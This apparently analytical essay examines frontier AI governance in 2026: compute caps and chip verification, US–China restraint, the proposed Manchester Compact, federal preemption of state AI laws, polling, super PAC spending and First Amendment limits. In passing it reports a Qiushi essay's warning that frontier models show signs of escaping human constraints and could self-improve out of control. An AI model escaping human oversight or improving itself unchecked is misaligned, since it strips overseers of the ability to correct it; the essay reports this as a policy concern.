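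Inspectors who know where a chip is still need to find out what it is computing. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they are processing. A developer would hand over a record of its training, and inspectors would rerun parts of the training to check whether the snapshots matched. This could catch a company that trained a larger model than it declared, but it requires changes to chips and a way to keep the weights secret. It works less well for reinforcement learning, because much of the computation resembles running a model for customers.

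Better algorithms are the more serious threat to a compute cap. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁴ in less than four and a half years, after about 6.6 halvings. If AI systems shortened the halving time to three months, the same reduction would take about 20 months.

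Scher and colleagues would respond by lowering the cap over time and banning research that makes training more efficient. The cap would also slow that research, because researchers need large experiments to learn which ideas work at scale. But a new algorithm can fit on a laptop, where satellites can't detect it. The treaty could probably delay dangerous systems for some years, which would be very valuable if scientists used the time well. Delaying them indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive control over what researchers study and publish.

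### The fear of concentrated power

Many critics fear this control most. An authority that can decide who owns more than 16 advanced chips has power over universities and small businesses as well as AI companies. The United States and China would also lead the coalition that set the limits, so smaller countries might have to obey rules that mainly protect the leaders' position. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint applies here too.

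Supporters answer that the alternative concentrates power even more. If a company built a controllable superintelligence, whoever commanded it could have an enormous advantage over every government and rival. Sanders argues that a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs" are already making the decision for everyone else. Lifland and colleagues list measures against concentrated power among the useful ways to spend an extra year.

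The answer works well for private companies but less well for governments. A ban that stopped companies but exempted the military would give the state a monopoly on the most dangerous systems. The Sanders–Casar summary says that "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence, and Congress would have to make clear that this includes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. A treaty could require that inspection reports be published, limit its authority to large clusters of chips, and give smaller countries seats on the body that sets the thresholds.

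The use of military force is harder to make acceptable. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that governments prepare to destroy any data centre that defies the treaty, even in a country that has not signed it. They argue that a state which announces this clearly in advance will rarely need to do it. Nuclear deterrence works in a similar way, but a nuclear explosion is easier to identify than a training run. A government might attack a data centre on suspicion of training a banned model when it was actually running weather forecasts.

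### Whether restraint hands the lead to China

Opponents of nearly every proposal in Congress argue that American limits would let China move ahead. Marcus calls the permanent ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind" because it would bind only the US. The objection is strongest against a long pause and weak against requiring companies to publish a safety framework, which takes them little time.

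How long the United States could pause without losing its lead depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American ones. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less capable models to distil and less advanced algorithms and models to steal. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and stops completely. Chinese developers would catch up in six months at full speed, but they would need a year if they could manage only half that speed without American work to copy. A shorter pause would shrink the American lead without ending it, and a speed limit would shrink it less than a pause would. But after catching up, Chinese developers could go on alone, so the argument supports a temporary unilateral slowdown but not a permanent one.

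China, a rival in AI development, has rules of its own. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow the government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. As a result, many Chinese chatbots face a hurdle before release that American ones do not. But the measures are largely about political content, and they exempt systems that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore run a dangerous model internally without breaking them.

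China may go further. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These standards could cover training and internal use. But the announcement included no cap on capabilities, and the State Council had already put an AI law on its legislative plan in 2023.

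The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on loss of control, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, or runaway recursive self-improvement, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

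*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report by Qiao and colleagues for the World Internet Conference, takes a similar position. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. It recommends that developers of systems that could do widespread, irreversible harm keep the ability to shut them down, and that countries coordinate how they verify safety commitments. The report is not an official statement by the Chinese government, and it proposes no limit on development.

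An American negotiator could read all this as sincere concern or as an attempt to slow a rival that is ahead. The evidence fits both readings, since a government that is behind gains from a pause even if it sees no danger. But it is now hard to claim that Chinese leaders would never discuss loss of control. Executives at American AI companies have also offered conditional restraint. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing, and that Amodei said something similar about a slowdown in February.

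Whether such offers can meet depends on verification. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10, racing at 0, and restraint while its rival secretly continues at −10. If *p* is the chance of secret cheating, restraint is the better choice when

10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* > 0, that is, when *p* < 50%.

Inspections would not have to be perfect to achieve that. But if the government expects to do well in a race and values racing at 5, it needs *p* below 25 percent. If it values racing at 10 or more, no inspection system will persuade it. The Qiushi essay matters because leaders who believe that even the winner would lose control put a low value on racing.

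### The United Nations, arms control and the Manchester Compact

In September, chief executives of technology companies appealed to the United Nations to act on their concerns about AI. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) connects this appeal with the bill that Sanders published on 23 September. The appeal was awkwardly timed because Trump, who was resisting calls for more oversight, had addressed the General Assembly a day earlier.

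The United Nations has the widest membership of any forum but little power to bind the countries that matter most for AI. General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations. The Security Council can impose obligations, but the United States and China can each veto them. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. The panel could help countries agree on the evidence before they negotiate a treaty, but it has no power to inspect data centres.

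Sanders would start with the United States and China, and Cappelletti expected AI safety to be a central part of Trump's talks with Xi Jinping that same week. Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison is encouraging in that, under their 1987 treaty, two governments that deeply distrusted each other destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let inspectors watch. But inspectors could count missiles, and neither side's economy depended on them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 may be a closer parallel, because it banned work that looks much like ordinary research and had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme.

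Britain is seeking a softer agreement in a broader forum. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham urged nations on 30 November to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

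The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so the Compact would reach almost every frontier developer. But the G20 works by consensus and has no means of enforcement, which makes vague wording likely. In 2023 Britain persuaded 28 countries, including the United States and China, to sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, but in 2025 both Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of a follow-up summit in Paris. The Compact would be a real advance if it committed governments to share incident reports or accept each other's inspectors, but a promise to keep humans in control, with no agreed test of control, would leave companies free to go on as before.

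Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. One argument for agreeing on principles first is that most frontier developers are outside Britain, and a strict national law might persuade Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, to move sensitive work to its American parent. Common principles would also spare companies from having to satisfy several incompatible laws.

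The case for agreeing international principles before legislating is much stronger for limits on development than for disclosure and inspection. Britain could require incident reports and access for its AI Security Institute now, with little risk of driving developers away, and then offer other countries a working example. A G20 summit would produce principles in late 2027 at the earliest, and Parliament would still have to turn them into law. Putting principles first also lets reluctant governments delay British legislation by refusing to agree.

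## State law, federal preemption and the votes for a bill

California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws while Congress was still debating drafts. Anyone writing a federal law now has to decide what happens to those state laws, a question members of Congress have fought over since the spring of 2025.

### Three kinds of preemption

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can displace, or preempt, state rules on almost any subject it has the power to regulate. For AI it has considered three ways of doing so:

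- A moratorium bans state rules and puts no federal rule in their place.
- A replacement puts a federal rule where matching state rules used to be, and leaves other state rules alone.
- A floor sets a national minimum, and states may demand more.

Suppose federal law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, California gives them 15 days, and another state gives them 24 hours. If the federal law replaces state law, the deadline is 72 hours everywhere. If it sets a floor, the deadline is 72 hours in California and 24 hours in the stricter state. A moratorium on state laws would remove both state deadlines without adding a federal one.

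### From a moratorium to a floor

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation into President Trump's budget bill. Senate rules let a budget bill pass with a simple majority, but only if its provisions are about federal money. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving broadband grants. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours liability for developers, called the new money "a fig leaf" in Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators also objected, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

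The margin makes the Senate look more hostile to preemption than it was. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the ban, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed removing it, released her own federal framework in March 2026. It would override at least some state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Senators who rejected a ban that offered nothing in return might still accept preemption as part of a trade.

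House leaders tried again that November to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. Trump urged them on, demanding "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Members of both parties opposed the move, and Republicans dropped it from the bill (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" ones from part of the broadband money. An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. That is difficult when the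 only complaint is that the law burdens companies in other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farms were in other states.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have preempted, for three years, every state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The July FRONTIER Act limited preemption to three subjects, and Trahan's November revision made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. In a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three current federal bills would preempt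 stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

### What "specifically regulating" would have displaced

The June draft defined development broadly, to include choosing a model's training goals, training or fine-tuning it, and deciding before release whether it was safe enough.

No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so Bullock compares it with phrases that courts have already interpreted. "Relating to" is very broad and covers any state law connected to the subject. "Expressly regulates", from a federal law on junk email, is narrow and sets a facial test, under which a state law is preempted only if its text names the forbidden subject. Bullock thinks "specifically regulating" lies between the two and that courts would probably apply a functional test, based on what a state law does in practice.

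His main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a 2012 Supreme Court case. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and argued that it was regulating sales. The Court held that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" and struck it down. If the ban had stood, any state could have avoided preemption by rewriting a slaughterhouse rule as a sales rule.

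Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, which protects children who use chatbots, is a hard case under this test. It regulates chatbot operators, so it would easily pass a facial test. Suppose an operator has to keep its chatbot from having sexual conversations with children. If an age check and a filter on the model's answers are enough, the law regulates conduct after deployment and survives. If filters fail too often and only retraining the model works, the law in effect regulates developers and probably falls. The outcome would depend on engineering evidence and could change as filters improved.

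Lawyers disagree about whether the draft would have preempted state laws on companion chatbots. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, DLA Piper expected these laws to remain unaffected because the draft exempted activities after deployment. Bullock says they might have been preempted. He thinks the draft would almost certainly have preempted a Texas law against developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

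California's SB 53 is an easier case. It requires developers to publish information about how they assess and control their models, so most of it would fail either test. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the state frontier laws, but this seems to conflict with the sponsors' account. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists SB 53 among the laws the draft would "federalize", meaning replace with a national version. It lists California's law on disclosing training data separately, among the laws to "preempt". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* notes that the draft itself did not distinguish between the two categories.

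The July bill dropped the disputed phrase. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office says the clause targets California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, and that it preserves laws protecting minors. California could still argue that the clause doesn't cover SB 53's obligations because they have been in force since January 2026 and so are not new.

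| Proposal | SB 53 | Idaho's chatbot law |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | A law like it would fall for ten years | Would probably fall for ten years |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Mostly falls for three years | Disputed |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Disclosure and incident rules probably fall, with no end date; whistleblower rules probably survive | Survives |
| FRONTIER Act (November) and SAFE AI Act | Survives where it is stronger than the federal rule | Survives |

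The July wording could preempt parts of California's next AI laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the June draft could conflict with some of the bills that legislators introduced in December. One of these, State Senator Becker's SB 27, would impose a waiting period before a company uses a new model to automate research. The waiting period would probably survive the July bill because it is not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirement. But SB 27 also provides for independent checks on how much computing power goes into research, and a court could well treat those as audits.

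Under a federal floor, it can also be hard to tell whether a state law is more protective, for example if it covers more incidents than the federal law but allows more time to report them. Congress could avoid much of the resulting litigation by telling courts to compare the laws rule by rule. By late November Trahan had published only a summary of her revision, so it was unclear whether it included such an instruction.

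### What differing rules cost

The usual argument for a single national rule is that companies waste money complying with many different ones. The best-known figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

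About $561 billion of this, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects if businesses adopt AI faster. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, according to Broadband Breakfast. It is more a forecast of economic growth than a measurement of compliance costs. It also covers state AI laws in general. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131, and very few of those concerned frontier models.

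There appears to be no independent measurement of what differing state AI rules cost. Such a measurement would have to separate the cost of the differences from the cost of having rules at all, since a national law would also require companies to hire lawyers and write reports. Suppose a developer spends $5 million a year complying with SB 53, and 20 more states pass laws that overlap with it by 90 percent. Each law adds $0.5 million, so the differences cost $10 million a year, or half a percent of revenue for a company that takes in $2 billion. If the laws overlap by only half, the differences cost $50 million a year. If one state requires what another forbids, a company can't comply with both, however much it spends.

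The frontier laws seem closer to the low-cost end of this range. Bullock calls the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois substantially identical, and CSIS sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. A developer can send much the same document to all three states.

The cost argument is stronger for a small company that sells hiring software or a chatbot across the country, because it has less revenue to pay for lawyers and faces a much wider variety of state rules. CCIA made this kind of argument in May 2026 against Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but Governor Ned Lamont signed it. Yet the July FRONTIER Act would have preempted only the state rules on frontier models, where duplication costs least, and left most rules on ordinary products in place.

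### National capacity and state experiments

There are also arguments for a national rule that don't depend on compliance costs. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in Bloomberg Government that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". A model that California allows can injure people in Ohio, who can't vote for California's legislators. Bullock argues that only the federal government has the expertise, money and constitutional role to handle AI as a national security problem. He wants Congress to start soon because he thinks the government needs years to build a capable regulator.

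These are good reasons to pass a federal law, but not to cancel state ones. The Commerce Department could hire experts and use classified intelligence while California kept collecting its own reports. Preemption requires a further reason, such as conflicting rules or the danger of letting too many offices hold secret information about a model's weaknesses.

Supporters of state action point out that states have enacted frontier AI laws and Congress has not. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that state lawmakers had been a backstop for technology policy for two decades. States have also tried different approaches. Illinois requires audits, and New York lets an agency write detailed rules. Bullock notes that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53, so Congress has already benefited from one state's experiment.

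States that experiment with AI laws can learn whether companies publish anything useful and how many incident reports a small office can read, both of which Congress would need to know. They won't learn which rule prevents catastrophes, because no state will see enough catastrophes to tell.

Bullock worried most about how the June draft would affect laws that states had not yet passed. He expected AI to become more dangerous between 2027 and 2029 and states to respond with laws that were politically impossible in 2026. Broad preemption would have blocked those laws and locked in a federal law designed for weaker models.

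Trahan's office presented the three-year limit as an answer to this, saying it would force Congress to return to the subject. But Roll Call reports that CAISI's authority would also have ended after three years. If Congress then failed to act, states would have regained their powers just as CAISI lost its authority. The July bill has no time limit on preemption. ARI also objects that the bill's preemption would take effect immediately, while the market for private verifiers would take years to develop. Under the bill's timetable for licensing verifiers, Illinois's audits could end 18 months or more before the full federal system replaced them. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that makes each state rule lapse only when the matching federal duty begins.

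The sponsors tried to keep the states involved by letting state attorneys general receive developers' confidential reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. This would have helped if a president told the Justice Department to ignore violations, but it would not have let a state respond to a danger that the federal rules missed.

Congress has used another compromise for cars. Since 1967 federal law has generally barred states from setting emission standards for new vehicles, but it lets California ask for a waiver, and other states may then copy California's standards, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. A similar arrangement for frontier AI would let one state experiment and spare developers from 50 different sets of rules, though it would give California even more influence over the rest of the country.

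### What the polls measure

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent said "about right" and 8 percent said "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In another September poll, described in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), only half of voters said AI was moving too fast. The polls sampled different groups, so the gap does not show that opinion changed.

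*Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 15 and 16 September, with a margin of error of 4 points. One question was "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?"

| Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 76% | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Innovation | 12% | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Not sure | 11% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

The small gap between the parties is unusual in American politics. In the same poll, 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy. Among all likely voters, 19 percent approved of that policy, 52 percent disapproved and 29 percent were not sure. AP-NORC found that 67 percent of adults disapproved. The option to answer "not sure" probably explains much of the difference, since 73 percent of the likely voters who gave an opinion disapproved.

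None of these questions was about a bill. Respondents give up nothing by choosing safety over innovation in a survey, and a senator cannot tell from the answer whether the same person would accept a three-month delay to a useful product, a licence requirement or the loss of a state law. Most people have probably never heard of preemption. The timing also matters, because the September poll took place soon after the extinction warnings, when AI was getting heavy news coverage.

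The AP-NORC results also suggest that a bill on catastrophic risk would address only part of what the public wants. People were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control. The June draft had provisions on jobs, but the July bill did not. Few people thought either party had an advantage on AI, so both could still gain from a popular law.

### Money in the midterms

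Companies and their investors tried to influence the next Congress through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, opposes strict regulation and got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. Public First supports stronger safeguards.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed the two networks' election filings. According to a summary of its figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million, or 42 percent, was spent for and against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill as a member of the New York State Assembly. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, but he said the spending had made AI a bigger issue.

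Leading the Future was more cautious after that. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. Only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

The general election went badly for the industry. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the combined spending of cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million. Their candidates won all the safe races, but in competitive races most of the money went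 to candidates who lost.

Public First had an interest in describing the results that way. Republicans lost control of Congress, so many of these candidates might have lost regardless of the spending on AI, and the results don't show that voters punished them for it. Bores's defeat may matter more to a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill. Many issues affect a general election, but a primary has few voters, and a sponsor now knows AI groups may spend millions on one. The money can therefore discourage bills even if it rarely changes who controls Congress.

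### Votes in the new Congress

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, so they will choose which bills get hearings and votes. Their control makes a federal floor more likely, because many of them object to displacing state laws. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto what passes. A law on frontier AI therefore needs either his signature or enough Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of both chambers required to override a veto.

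Republicans have some reasons to support a bill. In Hashim and colleagues' series on the 2028 election, Representative Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the kill switch bill, argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. Trahan argued in the same series that Democrats could not wait until 2028. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act shows that a Republican can back a strong bill, but Maloy is only one sponsor, and the bill would need dozens of votes.

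The White House is the larger obstacle. Since March it has argued that Congress should set a light national standard. A federal floor would do almost the opposite, because it would create a new federal regulator and leave state laws in place. Trump also needs a statute less than Congress does, because his officials have already used export controls and an informal deadline to get what they wanted from developers.

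Like voters, the companies support regulation in general more readily than any particular bill. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in December that governments would need in 2027 to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law", which commits Microsoft to nothing specific. OpenAI has gone further by backing the FRONTIER Act's outside reviews. Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would override some state laws. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the June draft in general but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill, even though that bill still contained preemption.

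Preemption was what the industry and many Republicans stood to gain from a federal law, and the November revision removed most of it. Companies might still want a statute to protect them from sudden orders like the one against Fable 5, but they may see little reason to lobby for a federal rule they would have to obey in addition to California's. Bullock suggested in July that most opposition from AI safety groups would end if federal frontier rules strictly displaced only state frontier rules. The FRONTIER Act came close to that, and ARI still objected to its timing and permanence. In September the coalition of twenty organizations asked for a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed.

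Congress could still compromise by replacing state rules on disclosure and incident reports for a few years, starting only when the federal duties begin, and leaving every other state law alone. Democrats would give up state rules that are nearly identical to the federal ones, and companies would have a single form to fill in. This compromise has a better chance of passing in 2027 than a licensing law or a ban, which would also need 60 Senate votes but would have fewer Republican supporters and more opposition from the industry.

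Even a popular compromise needs floor time, and none of the eleven AI bills that Saxena counted had received any by mid-September. Sponsors could instead attach the compromise to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. House leaders failed to attach preemption alone to that bill in 2025, but sponsors who had already agreed on the safety rules would have an easier case to make.

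## Courts, regulators and the speed of AI progress

If Congress passes a frontier AI law in 2027, the law will have to survive lawsuits, and an agency that can understand the models will have to enforce it while developers keep changing them.

### Eighteen months of progress

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If that pace held, 18 months would bring

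18 ÷ 3.6 = 5 doublings, or a factor of 2⁵ = 32.

In November, the best public models could do tasks that take up to 27 hours. Thirty-two times that is 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Standards that officials began drafting for models that can do a few days' work would first apply to models that can do several months' work.

Nobody knows whether the pace will hold. A shortage of chips or electricity could slow it, and AI systems that do AI research could speed it up. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and grew roughly 27-fold over the next 20 months, though METR has added harder tasks since then. The table compares the current pace with METR's early 2025 estimate of a seven-month doubling time.

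| Delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (the July FRONTIER Act's deadline for its main rules) | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months (the EU's gap between duties and enforcement) | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months (the SAFE AI Act) | 32 times | 5.9 times |

A model with a time horizon 32 times as long is not 32 times as dangerous, because time horizon does not measure whether a model will refuse a criminal's request or whether hospitals have repaired their software. It also provides little evidence about biology. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that progress in other skills may not have sped up as much. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing METR's chart as a sign that AI will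 soon replace much of the workforce.

The measure tracks the risk of cyberattacks better than it tracks other risks, because hacking is largely software work. A document from the Council of the EU cites research by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that the length of cyber tasks models could do unaided doubled over months, possibly at an increasing pace.

The calculation is a good reason to start different duties at different times. Developers already report incidents to California, so a federal reporting duty could begin within weeks. Standards for testing models take longer to write, and rushing them might be worse than issuing them late.

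### Keeping a law current

Congress can write a broad duty into law, such as taking adequate precautions against catastrophe, and leave the details to an agency, which can then change its rules without another vote in Congress. But federal rulemaking is slow. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office studied 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average. Congress can let an agency issue a temporary rule first and consider comments afterwards, which is much faster but gives companies little warning. Delegation also leaves decisions to officials whom voters did not elect, and a company that starts training a model today cannot know what those officials will consider "adequate" next year.

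Letting an agency update a threshold raises the same problem of control. In the EU, the European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold, but the European Parliament or the member governments can block a change by objecting within three months. Congress cannot reserve the same power for itself, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can overturn an agency's decision only by passing a law, which the president may veto. American legislators therefore have to let officials move a threshold largely on their own or require a new law for every change.

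An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a law, but they may fail to renew it. In autumn 2025, during a government shutdown, Congress let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lapse for about six weeks, although the law had wide support. The act protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. Expiry dates also give more bargaining power to those who would prefer no law, and companies may hesitate to spend money complying with rules that may soon expire.

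Congress could also use the "if-then" rules that Bommasani's group recommended, which set the response to a dangerous test result in advance. Mehta would base the normal level of safeguards on recent progress, measured over weeks to a few quarters, but tighten safeguards at once if a model crossed a danger threshold that officials had announced beforehand. Officials would review the reporting rules at least once a year and use a faster procedure for new kinds of risk.

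Legislators choose the consequences under this design, so it preserves more democratic control than an open-ended duty. Companies know what will happen if a model crosses the threshold, but not when one will. However, the design gives a lot of power to whoever writes the test, and it works only as well as the test does. Mehta also points to the American system for designating financial companies as systemically important, which regulators tightened in 2023 and proposed to loosen in 2026. A new administration could loosen AI thresholds in the same way.

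Capability triggers seem best for emergency powers, where waiting for a rule could be disastrous. Ordinary rulemaking suits standards that companies need time to plan for, as long as Congress sets a realistic deadline and says which requirements apply in the meantime.

### Forced disclosure and free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court said that states could require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, if the requirement was reasonable and not too burdensome. A federal appeals court later relied on *Zauderer* when it let the city of Berkeley make shops tell customers about radiation guidelines for mobile phones.

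The same court has been much less sympathetic to laws that make companies publish opinions. In 2022 California passed a law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. Elon Musk's X Corp. sued, and in 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that the reporting rules probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. In another case that year, the court blocked a requirement that websites assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content.

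SB 53 requires developers to disclose both facts, such as whether a thief stole a model's weights, and claims closer to opinion, such as whether their safeguards are adequate. A developer could argue that California is forcing it to publish views on a disputed danger. California could answer that the company is describing its own product and procedures, and that the state is concerned with physical harm, not with what people say online. California's argument seems stronger, but no court has settled whether a safety framework is a factual disclosure or a forced opinion.

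Legislators can reduce the risk by asking for specific facts, such as which tests a company ran and what the results were. They could also have companies send sensitive assessments to officials in confidence, as drug makers already do with much of their safety data, though confidential reports are less useful to the public. Legislators should also make a law's provisions severable, so that the rest survives if a judge strikes down one duty.

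### Whether a model is speech

Rules that restrict models themselves could face free-speech challenges, because courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that code was speech but still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. The same reasoning could support a rule against releasing a model that can attack a power grid.

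Licensing is more vulnerable because courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, meaning rules that require permission before publishing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said that a film censor had to decide quickly, go to court to block a film and carry the burden of proof. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled that export licences for encryption code failed this kind of test. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules, so the ruling never became a precedent.

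If courts treated publishing a model's weights as speech, a licensing rule that blocked release until officials acted would be hard to defend. Anthropic's draft, which would require the government to go to court, would be much easier to defend. But the weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read, so it is hard to say what they express. The Supreme Court has not decided whether weights or a model's answers count as protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

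### State laws and distant developers

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against other states' businesses or burden them excessively. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision on California's pork law made it harder to challenge state laws on these grounds.

But that law regulated meat sold in California. A state rule on how a company trains a model, or uses it internally, might apply to work done entirely in another state. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit struck down the part of a California law that made residents pay artists a royalty on art they resold outside the state. The pork decision may have weakened that ruling, but it did not establish that states could regulate transactions with no connection to them.

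California is better placed to regulate AI development than Illinois or New York, since many leading developers have their headquarters and staff there. A company that trains its models in Texas might have a stronger case against a rule from Illinois, although Illinois could still set conditions for selling those models to its residents. No court has settled how far a state may regulate the development of a model outside its borders, and a federal law would avoid that problem.

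### Agencies after *Loper Bright*

For 40 years, federal judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. In that case, a federal agency had required some herring boats to pay for the observers they carried, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day, but the statute did not clearly say that those boats had to pay. A law that put evaluators inside AI companies without saying who pays for them would invite a similar lawsuit.

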